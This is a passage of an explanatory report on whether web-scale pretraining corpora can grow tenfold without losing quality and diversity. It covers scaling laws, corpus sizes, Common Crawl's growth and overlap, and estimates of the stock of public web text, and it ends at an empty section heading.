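# Can web-scale text corpora grow tenfold or more without losing quality and diversity?

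## What is being asked, and why would a corpus need to grow tenfold?

A large language model is a program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when developers adjust it to better predict each next piece of text in an enormous collection called a corpus. Most of this text comes from the public web. Corpora have grown many times over since 2019, and forecasts that assume ever larger training runs also assume that this growth can continue. That depends partly on how much text exists, and also on the quality and diversity of the added text. A corpus ten times as large is of little use if the added text is junk or only repeats what the corpus already covered.

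A token is a word or part of a word. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that an English token averages about 0.8 words, or 4 bytes of plain text. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it; GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. A model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, each of which is called a FLOP.

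Web pages go through several cleaning steps before they become a corpus. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, document these steps for FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens. They started with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has collected snapshots of the web since 2007, and extracted the main text from each page, leaving out code, menus and other boilerplate. They removed adult sites with a blocklist, kept pages that a classifier identified as English, and applied quality filters, mostly simple rules against problems such as heavy repetition. They then removed identical and nearly identical documents, a step called deduplication, by searching for documents at least 75 per cent similar and keeping one from each cluster. Some further filtering produced the final corpus.

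### The Chinchilla law

The case for larger corpora rests on a regularity in the way loss falls. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. A short formula fits the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because the preceding text rarely determines the next word. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text, and it shrinks as D grows. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. The formula is named after Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues used to test their result.

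Their published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the data from the paper's plots and found a poor fit, which they traced to rounding and to an optimiser that had stopped too early. Their own estimate is:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.35 + 2085/D^0.37

The uncertainty is considerable (the standard error on 2085 is about 1,290), but the formula is good enough to show how much of a model's avoidable loss comes from limited size and how much from limited data. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the unrounded constants give a model-size term of 0.082 and a data term of 0.075, so the two contribute about equally. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the terms are 0.059 and 0.132, so more than two thirds of its avoidable loss came from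 too little text.

Suppose Chinchilla's developers had a hundred times the compute but no additional text. Using it all to train a larger model would cut the avoidable loss by about 42 per cent, and even an infinitely large model would not reduce the data term. With ten times the text and a model ten times larger, the same compute would cut the avoidable loss by about 56 per cent.

### Ten times the data, a hundred times the compute

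Each training token costs about six operations per parameter. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for generating code, derives the figure: the forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass, which works out the adjustments, takes about twice as much. Kaplan and colleagues had arrived at the same approximation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). It leaves out some work that depends on how long a passage the model handles at once, usually a small part of the total. The compute of a run is therefore about

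C = 6ND

For a fixed C, a larger model means fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the lowest loss lies near 20 training tokens per parameter, a split that researchers call compute-optimal. Putting N = D/20 into the cost gives C = 6D²/20, and solving for D gives

D = √(20C/6)

GPT-3, for example, was trained with about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. For that much compute, the rule prescribes roughly 1 trillion tokens and a model of 50 billion parameters, which is more than three times the text and less than a third of the parameters that OpenAI used.

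Because D grows with the square root of C, ten times the data goes with a hundred times the compute. Compute rises tenfold for the additional tokens and tenfold again for the larger model that should accompany them. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections follow this pattern, with a model of 1 trillion parameters needing 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 21.2 trillion tokens, and a model of 10 trillion parameters needing 1.30 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 216.2 trillion tokens.

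Developers had earlier followed a different rule. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. By their exponent, a tenfold increase in tokens would require about 5,000 times the compute, so a shortage of text would have been a distant concern. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments, which developers lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models. The loss partway through a long schedule is higher than it would be if the run had been planned to end at that point, so training on less text looked less effective than it was.

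Most large models of the time followed the older advice and trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Chinchilla, the test case, used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model of 280 billion parameters, but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on more than four times the tokens. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 per cent.

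The figure of 20 has held up reasonably well on Chinchilla's own data. Besiroglu and colleagues recover it with their corrected constants, whereas the published constants implied about 70. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2 per cent. They refitted the law under three readings of the counts and got about 20 each time.

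*Skaling* (2026) examines a separate set of training runs, known as Farseer, and finds that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows. Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the rival estimates lie between 20 and 40. If the ratio falls, the demand for text rises more slowly than the square root of compute, and a tenfold increase in data corresponds to more than a hundredfold increase in compute. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) nevertheless finds square-root growth in both the Chinchilla and the Farseer runs, so the dispute is partly about how to fit curves to the same data. The square root seems a fair working assumption, but the figure of 20 tokens per parameter deserves less trust, partly because the best ratio may depend on the text itself. Besiroglu and colleagues mention an earlier result that better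 data calls for fewer tokens per parameter.

Tokens may also not be the best unit for measuring a corpus. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the best model size grows in proportion to bytes of text, and token counts are proportional to bytes only if the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) stays the same. A tenfold comparison that uses one tokenizer is therefore unaffected.

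Many developers do not aim for the compute-optimal split. The rule of 20 minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, which is called overtraining. Villalobos and colleagues put the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 at close to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio and the 70-billion-parameter version at 10 times. Overtraining by a factor of k raises the data requirement by a factor of √k at the same compute, so overtraining by a factor of five takes about 2.2 times the text. As long as k stays constant, tenfold data still requires hundredfold compute. But a developer who keeps the model the same size and only trains it for longer needs just ten times the compute for ten times the data, so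 demand for text can grow faster than the basic rule suggests.

### Training tokens and unique tokens

D in these formulas is the number of training tokens, which counts every token the run processes, including repeats. The size of a corpus is its number of unique tokens, each counted once. When developers train on the same text several times, the number of training tokens is the number of unique tokens multiplied by the number of epochs, or full passes over the text. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, estimates in the post *the scaling "inconsistency"* that GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens came from about 238 billion unique ones.

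All the training runs behind the Chinchilla law lasted less than one epoch, so the law treats every training token as new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this limitation. Repeated text also helps, though generally less than new text, so training on ten times as many tokens does not necessarily require a corpus ten times as large.

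The number of unique tokens in a corpus depends on how duplicates are removed. Penedo and colleagues started with 36 trillion tokens of filtered Common Crawl text. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, while removing them across all snapshots together left 4 trillion. The same corpus can therefore grow tenfold by one method of counting and much less by another.

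### Quality and domain diversity

There is no accepted measure of the quality of training text. Villalobos and colleagues use a working definition that they consider vague: one dataset has higher quality than another if training on it leads to better performance at a similar size. Under this definition, style, accuracy and spelling matter only if they affect the model's performance.

Penedo and colleagues compared versions of a corpus by training models of 1.71 billion parameters that were identical except for their data, usually on 28 billion tokens and sometimes on 350 billion. They then averaged each model's scores on eight benchmarks of common sense and knowledge. The result depends on the choice of benchmarks and on the scale of training. Even 350 billion tokens is only about 2 per cent of FineWeb, so a test like this can judge a typical slice of a corpus. It is much less informative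 about what a model would gain from the whole corpus, which is what we would want to know about one ten times larger.

Attempts to judge text quality without such experiments have a mixed record. Most people would rank books above YouTube comments and would probably be right, but Villalobos and colleagues cite work in which carefully filtered web text outperformed hand-assembled collections. Automatic scores can also mislead. Gao (2021) found in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that filtering Common Crawl very aggressively made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks, and suspected that the filter's score had stopped tracking the quality of the text.

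*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a quality term to the scaling law, but the experiment had to vary quality artificially. It assigned an existing cleaned web corpus a quality of 1.0 and then corrupted some of the samples, so a dataset with a quarter of its samples corrupted had a quality of 0.75. This design is sensible for studying noise, but it provides no way to score the quality of an ordinary web page.

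Domain diversity is how widely and evenly a corpus covers topics, kinds of document, languages and sources. It overlaps with quality, since a model trained only on a narrow range of text will do badly on broad tests. But a high-quality corpus can still lack diversity. A collection of only court opinions might pass every filter and teach a model very little about cooking. Tests on a handful of benchmarks would also miss many such gaps.

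### Two starting points

Doubts about growing a corpus tenfold go back at least to the discussion of GPT-3. OpenAI's early scaling laws contained a contradiction, because with enough compute the predicted loss fell below the best loss that the training text could support. In a blog post, nostalgebraist explained a resolution from a later OpenAI paper. Larger models extract more from each token, and at about GPT-3's size a single pass already extracts most of what is there, so further progress needs more text. One commenter on the post had seen no "convincing evidence" that anyone could build comparably good and diverse datasets 10 or 100 times as large. The commenter argued that a general crawl brings in subjects that no researcher would have thought to look for, whereas specialised collections add only what somebody deliberately finds. Another commenter objected that a site such as GitHub,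 where programmers share code, itself broadly reflects the world.

The size in question there was GPT-3's. The post put the whole of Common Crawl at 410 billion tokens, but that was only the filtered portion in GPT-3's training set, and Penedo and colleagues later drew 15 trillion from the archive. "Tenfold" has therefore come to mean two quite different things. From the corpora of 2019 to 2021 (WebText, which OpenAI built for GPT-2 out of pages linked on Reddit; the Pile, an open mixture of web text and other sources; and GPT-3's training set) it means going from at most a few hundred billion tokens to a few trillion. From the corpora now in use, which run to tens of trillions, it means hundreds of trillions. The rule of 20 gives a sense of the scale, with 300 billion and 15 trillion tokens as round starting values and each token used once:

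| Starting point | Training tokens | Compute-optimal parameters | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training run | 0.3 trillion | 15 billion | 2.7 × 10²² |
| Ten times that | 3 trillion | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| A corpus of FineWeb's size | 15 trillion | 750 billion | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Ten times that | 150 trillion | 7.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁷ |

The answers can differ because the additional text has to come from different places. The Pile's Common Crawl portion came from a single snapshot, as Penedo and colleagues note, while FineWeb drew on 96. Much of the growth since 2021 could therefore come from pages already in the archive that earlier corpora had not used. A corpus ten times the size of FineWeb cannot grow the same way, because FineWeb used every snapshot available at the time. The evidence also differs. Researchers can compare models trained on older and newer corpora,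 but for a corpus of several hundred trillion tokens they have only samples and extrapolation.

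## How large are today's corpora, and how fast did they grow?

### WebText and the Pile

People who ask for text "comparable" to that of the early language models usually have WebText or the Pile in mind.

OpenAI built WebText for GPT-2, the model introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019). Common Crawl was large enough but unreliable, and sorting it by hand would have been too expensive, so OpenAI relied on the users of Reddit, a discussion site where members post and vote on links. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI took every link posted up to December 2017 with a score of at least 3, removed duplicate URLs, excluded Wikipedia and cleaned the rest with unpublished rules. This reduced about 45 million links to 8 million documents, or 40 GB of text.

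Developers often gave sizes in gigabytes at the time. At 4 bytes per token, the conversion for WebText is

40 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token = 10 × 10⁹ tokens

or roughly 10 billion tokens.

Choosing pages this way yields a limited amount of text. OpenWebText2, an open imitation of WebText, applied the same minimum score to all Reddit submissions from 2005 to April 2020 and collected 17.1 million documents, totalling 65.9 GB or about 16 billion tokens. That was only 65 per cent more text than WebText, with more than two additional years of links and somewhat different cleaning. Reaching a trillion tokens would have required about sixty times as much text as this method collected from fifteen years of Reddit links.

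EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, instead combined 22 smaller datasets into the Pile, which it released at the end of 2020. The Pile holds 825 GiB (886 GB), or about 220 billion tokens by the same conversion. Web pages supplied about 35 per cent of the bytes, most of them from Common Crawl and the rest from OpenWebText2. Scientific and medical papers supplied another 20 per cent. The remainder included books, program code from GitHub, American court opinions, patents, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, film subtitles, chat logs and e-mails from the bankrupt company Enron. EleutherAI also gave extra weight to the sources it thought best, so one pass over the Pile includes Wikipedia three times.

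Many of these sources are still in use. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, lists court opinions, patents, Stack Exchange and chat logs among its training data. But such collections have grown far less than the web portion. The model's training data includes 107 billion words of academic papers, or about 134 billion tokens, roughly three times what the Pile held. It also includes 3.5 trillion words of English web text from a corpus called TxT360, or about 4.4 trillion tokens, more than fifty times what the Pile held. The mixture has therefore changed as well as grown. The Pile had less than two tokens of web text for every token of papers, while the K2-V2 data has about 33.

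### Open corpora from 2019 to 2026

The table gives sizes as the makers reported them, except for WebText, C4, the Pile and TxT360, whose sizes were converted to tokens from gigabytes or words. The last column matters as much as the token count.

| Corpus and maker | Date | Source | Languages | Tokens (trillions) | Count before or after deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText (OpenAI) | 2019 | Pages linked on Reddit | English | 0.01 | After |
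| C4 (Google) | 2019 | One Common Crawl snapshot | English | 0.2 | After |
| GPT-3's training set (OpenAI) | 2020 | Common Crawl, Reddit links, books, Wikipedia | Mostly English | 0.5 | After |
| The Pile (EleutherAI) | 2020 | 22 sources | Mostly English | 0.22 | After, for the web portions |
| RefinedWeb (Technology Innovation Institute) | 2023 | Common Crawl | English | 5, of which 0.6 public | After |
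| RedPajama-V2 (Together) | 2023 | 84 Common Crawl snapshots | Five European languages | Over 100; 30 | Before; after |
| FineWeb (Hugging Face) | 2024 | 96 Common Crawl snapshots | English | 15 | After, within each snapshot only |
| DCLM-Pool (DataComp research group) | 2024 | Common Crawl up to 2022 | All | 240 | Before |
| DCLM-Baseline (same group) | 2024 | DCLM-Pool | English | 3.8 | After, in separate portions |
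| TxT360, web portion (LLM360) | 2024 | 99 Common Crawl snapshots | English | 4.4 | After, across all snapshots |
| Nemotron-CC (Nvidia) | 2024 | Common Crawl | English | 6.3, of which 1.9 synthetic | After, across all snapshots |
| HPLT 3.0 (European research project) | 2025 | Internet Archive and Common Crawl | Nearly 200 | 30 | After |
| Dolma 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | 2025 | Common Crawl, scientific PDFs, code | Mostly English | 9.3; 5.9 in the training mixture | After |
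| CuraWeb (Meituan) | 2026 | Common Crawl, 2013 to 2024 | English | 2 | After |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on less than half of the Common Crawl portion of its dataset but repeated Wikipedia more than three times. This is how a dataset of 500 billion tokens could yield the 238 billion unique tokens that nostalgebraist estimated.

The largest corpora in the table need cleaning before they are used for training. DCLM-Pool contains 240 trillion tokens because it includes the uncleaned text of every page that Common Crawl had saved up to 2022. DCLM-Baseline, the corpus that the same team recommends, is about a sixtieth of that size.

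Fully deduplicated English corpora are much smaller than the headline figures, and different teams arrive at similar sizes. Penedo and colleagues had 4 trillion tokens left after removing duplicates across all snapshots, TxT360's web portion has about 4.4 trillion, and Nemotron-CC contains 4.4 trillion tokens of original text. The teams filtered differently, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, a little over 4 trillion tokens seems a fair estimate of the distinct English text that the usual methods extract from Common Crawl. FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens include many copies of the same pages, and the blog Educating Silicon compares training on them to training for several epochs in which the most widely copied pages appear most often.

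Newer corpora are not always larger. RedPajama-V2 had 30 trillion deduplicated tokens in 2023, and HPLT 3.0 was about the same size two years later, with far more languages and stricter cleaning. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drew on twelve years of snapshots but kept only 2 trillion tokens because it was competing on quality and variety. The jump in size came between 2020 and 2023, when developers began to use nearly all the snapshots.

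### Common Crawl

Most of these corpora come from Common Crawl, so its growth limits theirs. Common Crawl now publishes about one crawl a month. The October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages and 371 TiB of uncompressed content (a TiB is about 1.1 trillion bytes). A year earlier, the crawl had 2.61 billion pages and 468 TiB, so the number of pages per crawl has fallen by 17 per cent. Most of this volume is page code. In the August 2026 crawl, the compressed plain text files take up 5.84 TiB, about 7 per cent of the space the full pages take up.

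Many of the pages are repeat visits. *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2025) reports 747 million addresses never visited before, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports 479 million, and *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.7 billion. Between 23 and 33 per cent of the pages in each of these crawls came from new addresses.

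Common Crawl claims in its overview, reproduced in beSpacific's *Common Crawl*, that its archive holds over 300 billion pages collected over 19 years. It also claims to add 3 to 5 billion new pages a month, which does not fit the release notes. The total is still plausible, because Nagel (2023), one of the organisation's engineers, counted 240 billion captured pages as of February 2023 in a set of slides titled *Common Crawl*, and monthly crawls since then would bring this above 300 billion. Those captures covered only 70 billion distinct addresses, so Common Crawl had saved each address more than three times on average.

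Twelve crawls a year, each with 0.5 to 0.75 billion new addresses, add 6 to 9 billion addresses a year to Common Crawl's archive. At that pace, growing from the 70 billion addresses of 2023 to 700 billion would take at least seventy years, which is too slow to be useful to AI developers. Common Crawl could crawl faster with more money, and Nagel describes its crawls as samples that do not attempt to cover the whole web.

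#### How much do the crawls overlap?

How much two crawls overlap depends on whether one compares addresses, sites or content. *ClueWeb22* (a 2022 paper on a separate web collection) compares the crawls of July and August 2022 and finds little overlap in addresses but a large overlap in domains, the registered names of sites. The two crawls had mostly fetched different pages from the same sites. For content, Common Crawl uses the Jaccard similarity, the number of items that two crawls share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlaps between monthly crawls are small, comparable to the 1 per cent error of the counting method.

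Small overlaps between pairs of crawls can add up to an archive in which more than three quarters of the documents are copies. Li and colleagues extracted the text of 184.9 billion documents from Common Crawl and had 41.4 billion left after deleting exact copies, so each distinct document had appeared about 4.5 times on average. The copies are spread over roughly 100 crawls. If they were spread evenly, a document in one crawl would have 3.5 other copies among the 99 other crawls, and so about a 3.5 per cent chance of appearing in any particular one. The corresponding Jaccard similarity between two crawls is a little under 2 per cent.

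Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, model this kind of repetition at the level of domains. They treat the web that the crawler can reach as an urn. Each crawl samples a fraction c of its contents, and between one crawl and the next a fraction α survives while new items replace the rest. The share of one crawl that appears again Δt crawls later should then be

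g(Δt) = c·α^Δt

With this formula, no single pair of values could explain both the overlap between crawls and the number of new domains found over time. Paris and colleagues therefore added a permanent core, a fraction κ of the urn that every crawl visits:

g(Δt) = κ + (1 − κ)·c·α^Δt

Here c and α describe only the part that changes between crawls. Fitted to 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025, the model gave a core of about 40 per cent of domains for both kinds of data. It simplifies by assuming that core domains appear in every crawl, and the two fits still disagree somewhat. But it explains why additional crawls add fewer new domains than their page counts suggest, since much of each crawl returns to sites the archive already covers.

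### How many tokens do developers train on?

Developers who publish a figure usually give the number of training tokens, whereas Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* counts unique tokens.

| Model and developer | Date | Training tokens (trillions) | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 0.3 | Repeats of the smaller sources |
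| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 2022 | 1.4 | Text and code |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | 2023 | 2 | Text and code |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | 15 | Text and code |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 14.8 | Text and code |
| Gemma 3, largest version (Google) | 2025 | 14 | Text and images |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 2025 | About 40 | Text, images and video |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2025 | 36 | 119 languages, text from PDFs, synthetic text |
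| K2-V2 (Mohamed bin Zayed University) | 2025 | 12 | Deliberate repeats, synthetic text |
| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | 2026 | 17 | Over 8 trillion synthetic tokens |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 2026 | 28.5 | Text and code |

Only some of these totals can be used to estimate how much human-written text the developers had. K2-V2's total is unusually well documented. Besides the 4.4 trillion tokens of English web text, its training data included 950 billion words (about 1.2 trillion tokens) of questions and answers that another model had generated from TxT360's documents. Papers and mathematics add about half a trillion tokens. These parts come to roughly 6 trillion tokens, about half of the run, and the rest is code, other languages and intentional repetition. The developers first removed all duplicates and then repeated the documents they considered best, judging partly by how many years each had stayed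 on the web.

Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion training tokens are a poor guide to the supply of text because an unknown share comes from images and video. Qwen3's 36 trillion is closer to a count of text, but it includes text that Alibaba's earlier models extracted from PDFs or generated themselves. Arcee AI reports that nearly half of Trinity Large's training tokens are synthetic.

Several leading developers do not disclose how much data their main models were trained on, so outsiders have to guess. OpenAI gave no figure for GPT-4 or GPT-5, Anthropic has given none for its Claude models, and Google reports the size of Gemma's training run but not Gemini's. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Datasets Used to Train GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-NeoX-20B*, a survey of models up to early 2022, already reported that nearly all major laboratories had fallen behind in documenting even the size of their datasets.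 For GPT-4, Educating Silicon cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of 13 trillion training tokens over two epochs, or 6.5 trillion unique tokens, and notes that Epoch itself calls the estimate speculative.

Growth in disclosed training token counts has slowed. They rose fiftyfold in about four years, from GPT-3 to Llama 3. GLM-5 came out almost two years later and used 1.9 times as many tokens as Llama 3, and Qwen3 used 2.4 times as many. Companies that don't disclose their counts may have gone further, particularly since some have their own web crawls, but there is no public evidence either way.

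### Growth so far and the next factor of ten

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports no duplicate documents in C4 or in OpenWebText, an earlier open copy of WebText. A fair comparison with those corpora would therefore use a modern one whose makers removed duplicates just as thoroughly, such as TxT360. The larger headline figures are still a useful measure of what developers train on.

| Corpus today | Tokens | Growth since WebText | Growth since the Pile | Ten times today's size |
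|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxT360, English web text without duplicates | 4.4 trillion | 440-fold | 20-fold | 44 trillion |
| FineWeb, English with duplicates across snapshots | 15 trillion | 1,500-fold | 70-fold | 150 trillion |
| HPLT 3.0, nearly 200 languages | 30 trillion | 3,000-fold | 140-fold | 300 trillion |

By any of these counts, open corpora have grown more than tenfold since the Pile and more than a hundredfold since WebText. Another tenfold increase is much harder to get from the same archive. A corpus ten times the size of FineWeb would be more than half the size of DCLM-Pool, and one ten times the size of HPLT 3.0 would be larger than all of DCLM-Pool, even though DCLM-Pool includes junk, duplicates and many languages.

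## How much public text exists?

Common Crawl holds only part of the web, so a corpus could still grow by adding pages the archive has missed. The most detailed estimate of how much text those pages hold comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who published it in 2022 and revised it in 2024. They measure the indexed web, the pages that search engines keep in their indexes.

Counting every page on the web makes little sense, because web servers can generate pages without limit. Stanford NLP Group's *Index size and estimation* gives the example of yahoo.com, where any made-up address used to return a valid page saying that no such page existed. Google knew of 30 trillion addresses in 2013 and 130 trillion in 2016, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Knows Of 130 Trillion Pages On The Web* (2016), but it had not indexed them all. The size of a search engine's index is a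 better guide to the amount of useful text, because the search engine has already left out much of the junk.

For the indexed web, Villalobos and colleagues calculate the raw stock (all the text before any cleaning) as a product:

S = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − y₀)

N is the number of pages, B is the average number of bytes of text per page, and T is the number of tokens per byte. The last factor accounts for the stock's growth at a rate g from a base year y₀ to the year y.

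### The number of pages in Google's index

Search engines rarely disclose how many pages they index. They do report roughly how many pages contain a given word, and van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016), in *Estimating search engine index size variability*, used these reports to infer the total. They started with a reference collection of web pages in which they could count everything. If a word appears on half of the reference pages, and Google reports 1 million pages with that word, then Google's index should have about 2 million pages. In general,

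index size = pages Google reports for the word × (all reference pages ÷ reference pages with the word)

An estimate based on a single word could be misleading, since some words are much more common in one kind of text than in another. Van den Bosch and colleagues therefore averaged the results for 28 words, from very common ones such as "and" to rare ones such as "reticular". Their reference collection was 531,624 pages from a web directory called DMOZ. When they tested the method on collections of known size, the estimates were within 4 per cent for Wikipedia and for other DMOZ pages, but 126 per cent too high for a collection of New York Times articles. The method works when the unknown collection resembles the reference pages, but can fail badly otherwise.

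Villalobos and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 words, using RefinedWeb, an English corpus made from Common Crawl, as the reference collection. They estimated the size of Google's index separately from each word. The median estimate was 250 billion pages and the mean was 330 billion, with a 95 per cent interval of 100 to 1,200 billion. This interval describes the spread of the single-word estimates. The sampling error of their median would be far smaller, so the interval leaves some room for errors that affect all the words at once.

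### From pages to tokens

The average page in Common Crawl had about 6,100 bytes of plain text, excluding page code, in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021. Villalobos and colleagues use 7,000 bytes as their estimate, with those two values as the ends of their interval.

For the last step, they assume 4 bytes per token, with an interval of 2 to 5. *The Life of a Token*, a 2026 paper, uses the same figure for text that is mostly English. The ratio can differ in other languages. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a family of Romanian models, gives 4.85 bytes per token for its corpus and warns that a tokenizer designed for English would produce a substantially different token count from the same text. This uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainty in the number of pages.

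Multiplying the central values gives

250 × 10⁹ pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 × 10¹² tokens

or about 440 trillion. The published estimate is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion, with a 95 per cent interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each input, multiplies the values together, and takes the median of all the results.

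Random variation alone would not raise the median, because the inputs have log-normal distributions (their logarithms follow a bell curve), and the median of a product of independent log-normal inputs is the product of their medians. Villalobos and colleagues do not explain the difference, but either of two features of their model could account for it. The middle of the range from 2 to 5 bytes per token is 3.2 on a logarithmic scale, and using 3.2 instead of 4 would give about 550 trillion. Three years of growth at 5 per cent would raise 440 trillion to a little over 500 trillion.

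The gap between 440 and 510 trillion matters much less than the width of the interval. If we treat the three inputs as independent and accept their published intervals, nearly 90 per cent of the variance (again on a logarithmic scale) comes from the number of pages, so better measurements of page length or tokenization would hardly narrow the interval.

### Common Crawl and the whole web

The same calculation gives an estimate of 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl's raw stock, with an interval of 100 to 260 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues count 75 billion distinct web addresses in the archive, which at 7,000 bytes per page comes to about 130 trillion tokens. DCLM-Pool is larger, at 240 trillion tokens, because it includes repeated captures of the same pages.

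The indexed web holds about four times as much text as Common Crawl, so developers who crawled everything in Google's index would probably fall well short of a tenfold increase over Common Crawl.

A second method starts with the people who write the text. From user statistics for large online platforms, Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024. For Facebook, for example, they assume 3 billion users who each write one post of 60 tokens and five comments of 26 tokens a month. That comes to about 7 trillion tokens a year, which they put at 10 trillion. They then assume that the average user has always written the same amount per year, so the total is

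stock = tokens written in 2024 × (person-years of internet use so far ÷ internet users in 2024)

Population figures and the share of people online over time give the total person-years of internet use. Most people came online fairly recently, so the total text written online is only about ten times what people wrote in 2024. The estimate for the whole web is 3,100 trillion tokens, with an interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion.

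That interval looks surprisingly narrow for such a rough method. Its upper end is 2.7 times its lower end, almost the same as the ratio of 500 trillion to 180 trillion, so it seems to reflect little besides uncertainty about how much people wrote in 2024. It doesn't account for the possibility that people wrote much more or less per year in the past. Villalobos and colleagues also mistakenly convert an average private message of 5.66 words to 4.5 tokens, although their own ratio of 0.8 words per token gives about 7.

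The 3,100 trillion tokens include private messages and posts on closed platforms, which web crawlers cannot reach. Villalobos and colleagues use the figure as an upper bound on the indexed web. The estimate of 510 trillion falls below this bound, so it is not absurdly high, but we can't tell from the bound how much of the rest developers could use.

### From raw text to effective stock

Much of the raw stock is too low in quality to train on. Villalobos and colleagues assume, based on other researchers' filtering experiments, that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting performance. They then increase their estimate of the stock to account for training on the same text several times. The experiments they rely on suggest that repetition can multiply the effective stock by at most 3 to 15, but reaching the upper end would take an impractical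 number of epochs, so they cap the multiplier at 5. Their summary for Epoch's website gives the range as 2 to 5.

We can approximately reproduce their result by taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale:

| Step | Range | Central value | Stock after this step (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text in the indexed web | 130 to 2,100 trillion | 510 trillion | 510 |
| Share good enough to train on | 10 to 40 per cent | 20 per cent | About 100 |
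| Gain from repeated use | 2 to 5 times | 3.2 times | About 320 |

The published estimate of the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. It adjusts the raw stock for quality, which divides it by about five, and for repetition, which multiplies it by about three. The quality adjustment is less certain, with a fourfold range compared with a 2.5-fold range for repetition. The two adjustments mostly cancel out, so the effective stock is fairly close to the raw stock.

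However, the effective stock measures how much new text would be as useful as the available text used repeatedly, not the size of a corpus that anyone could build. For a corpus of unique tokens, the relevant figure is the 100 trillion in the middle row. This is over 400 times the size of the Pile, so there was always enough text to build corpora ten or a hundred times larger than the early ones. Today's corpora have much less room to grow, since 100 trillion tokens is only a little more than three times the size of HPLT 3.0.

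Villalobos and colleagues report that about 45 per cent of Common Crawl's pages are in English. If the same share holds for usable tokens across the indexed web, about 46 trillion of those tokens are in English. That is about ten times the 4.4 trillion tokens of deduplicated English web text in TxT360, but a corpus that large would need nearly every usable English page in Google's index.

In 2022 the same researchers estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, one thirtieth of their 2024 figure. Nearly all of the increase came from new findings about which text is useful and how often developers can use it, rather than from growth of the web. The researchers had first assumed that high-quality data would be a roughly even mix of web text and curated sources such as books and papers, so the scarcer curated sources limited the total. Later experiments showed that carefully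 filtered web text could do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Allowing for repetition raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

### A count by source

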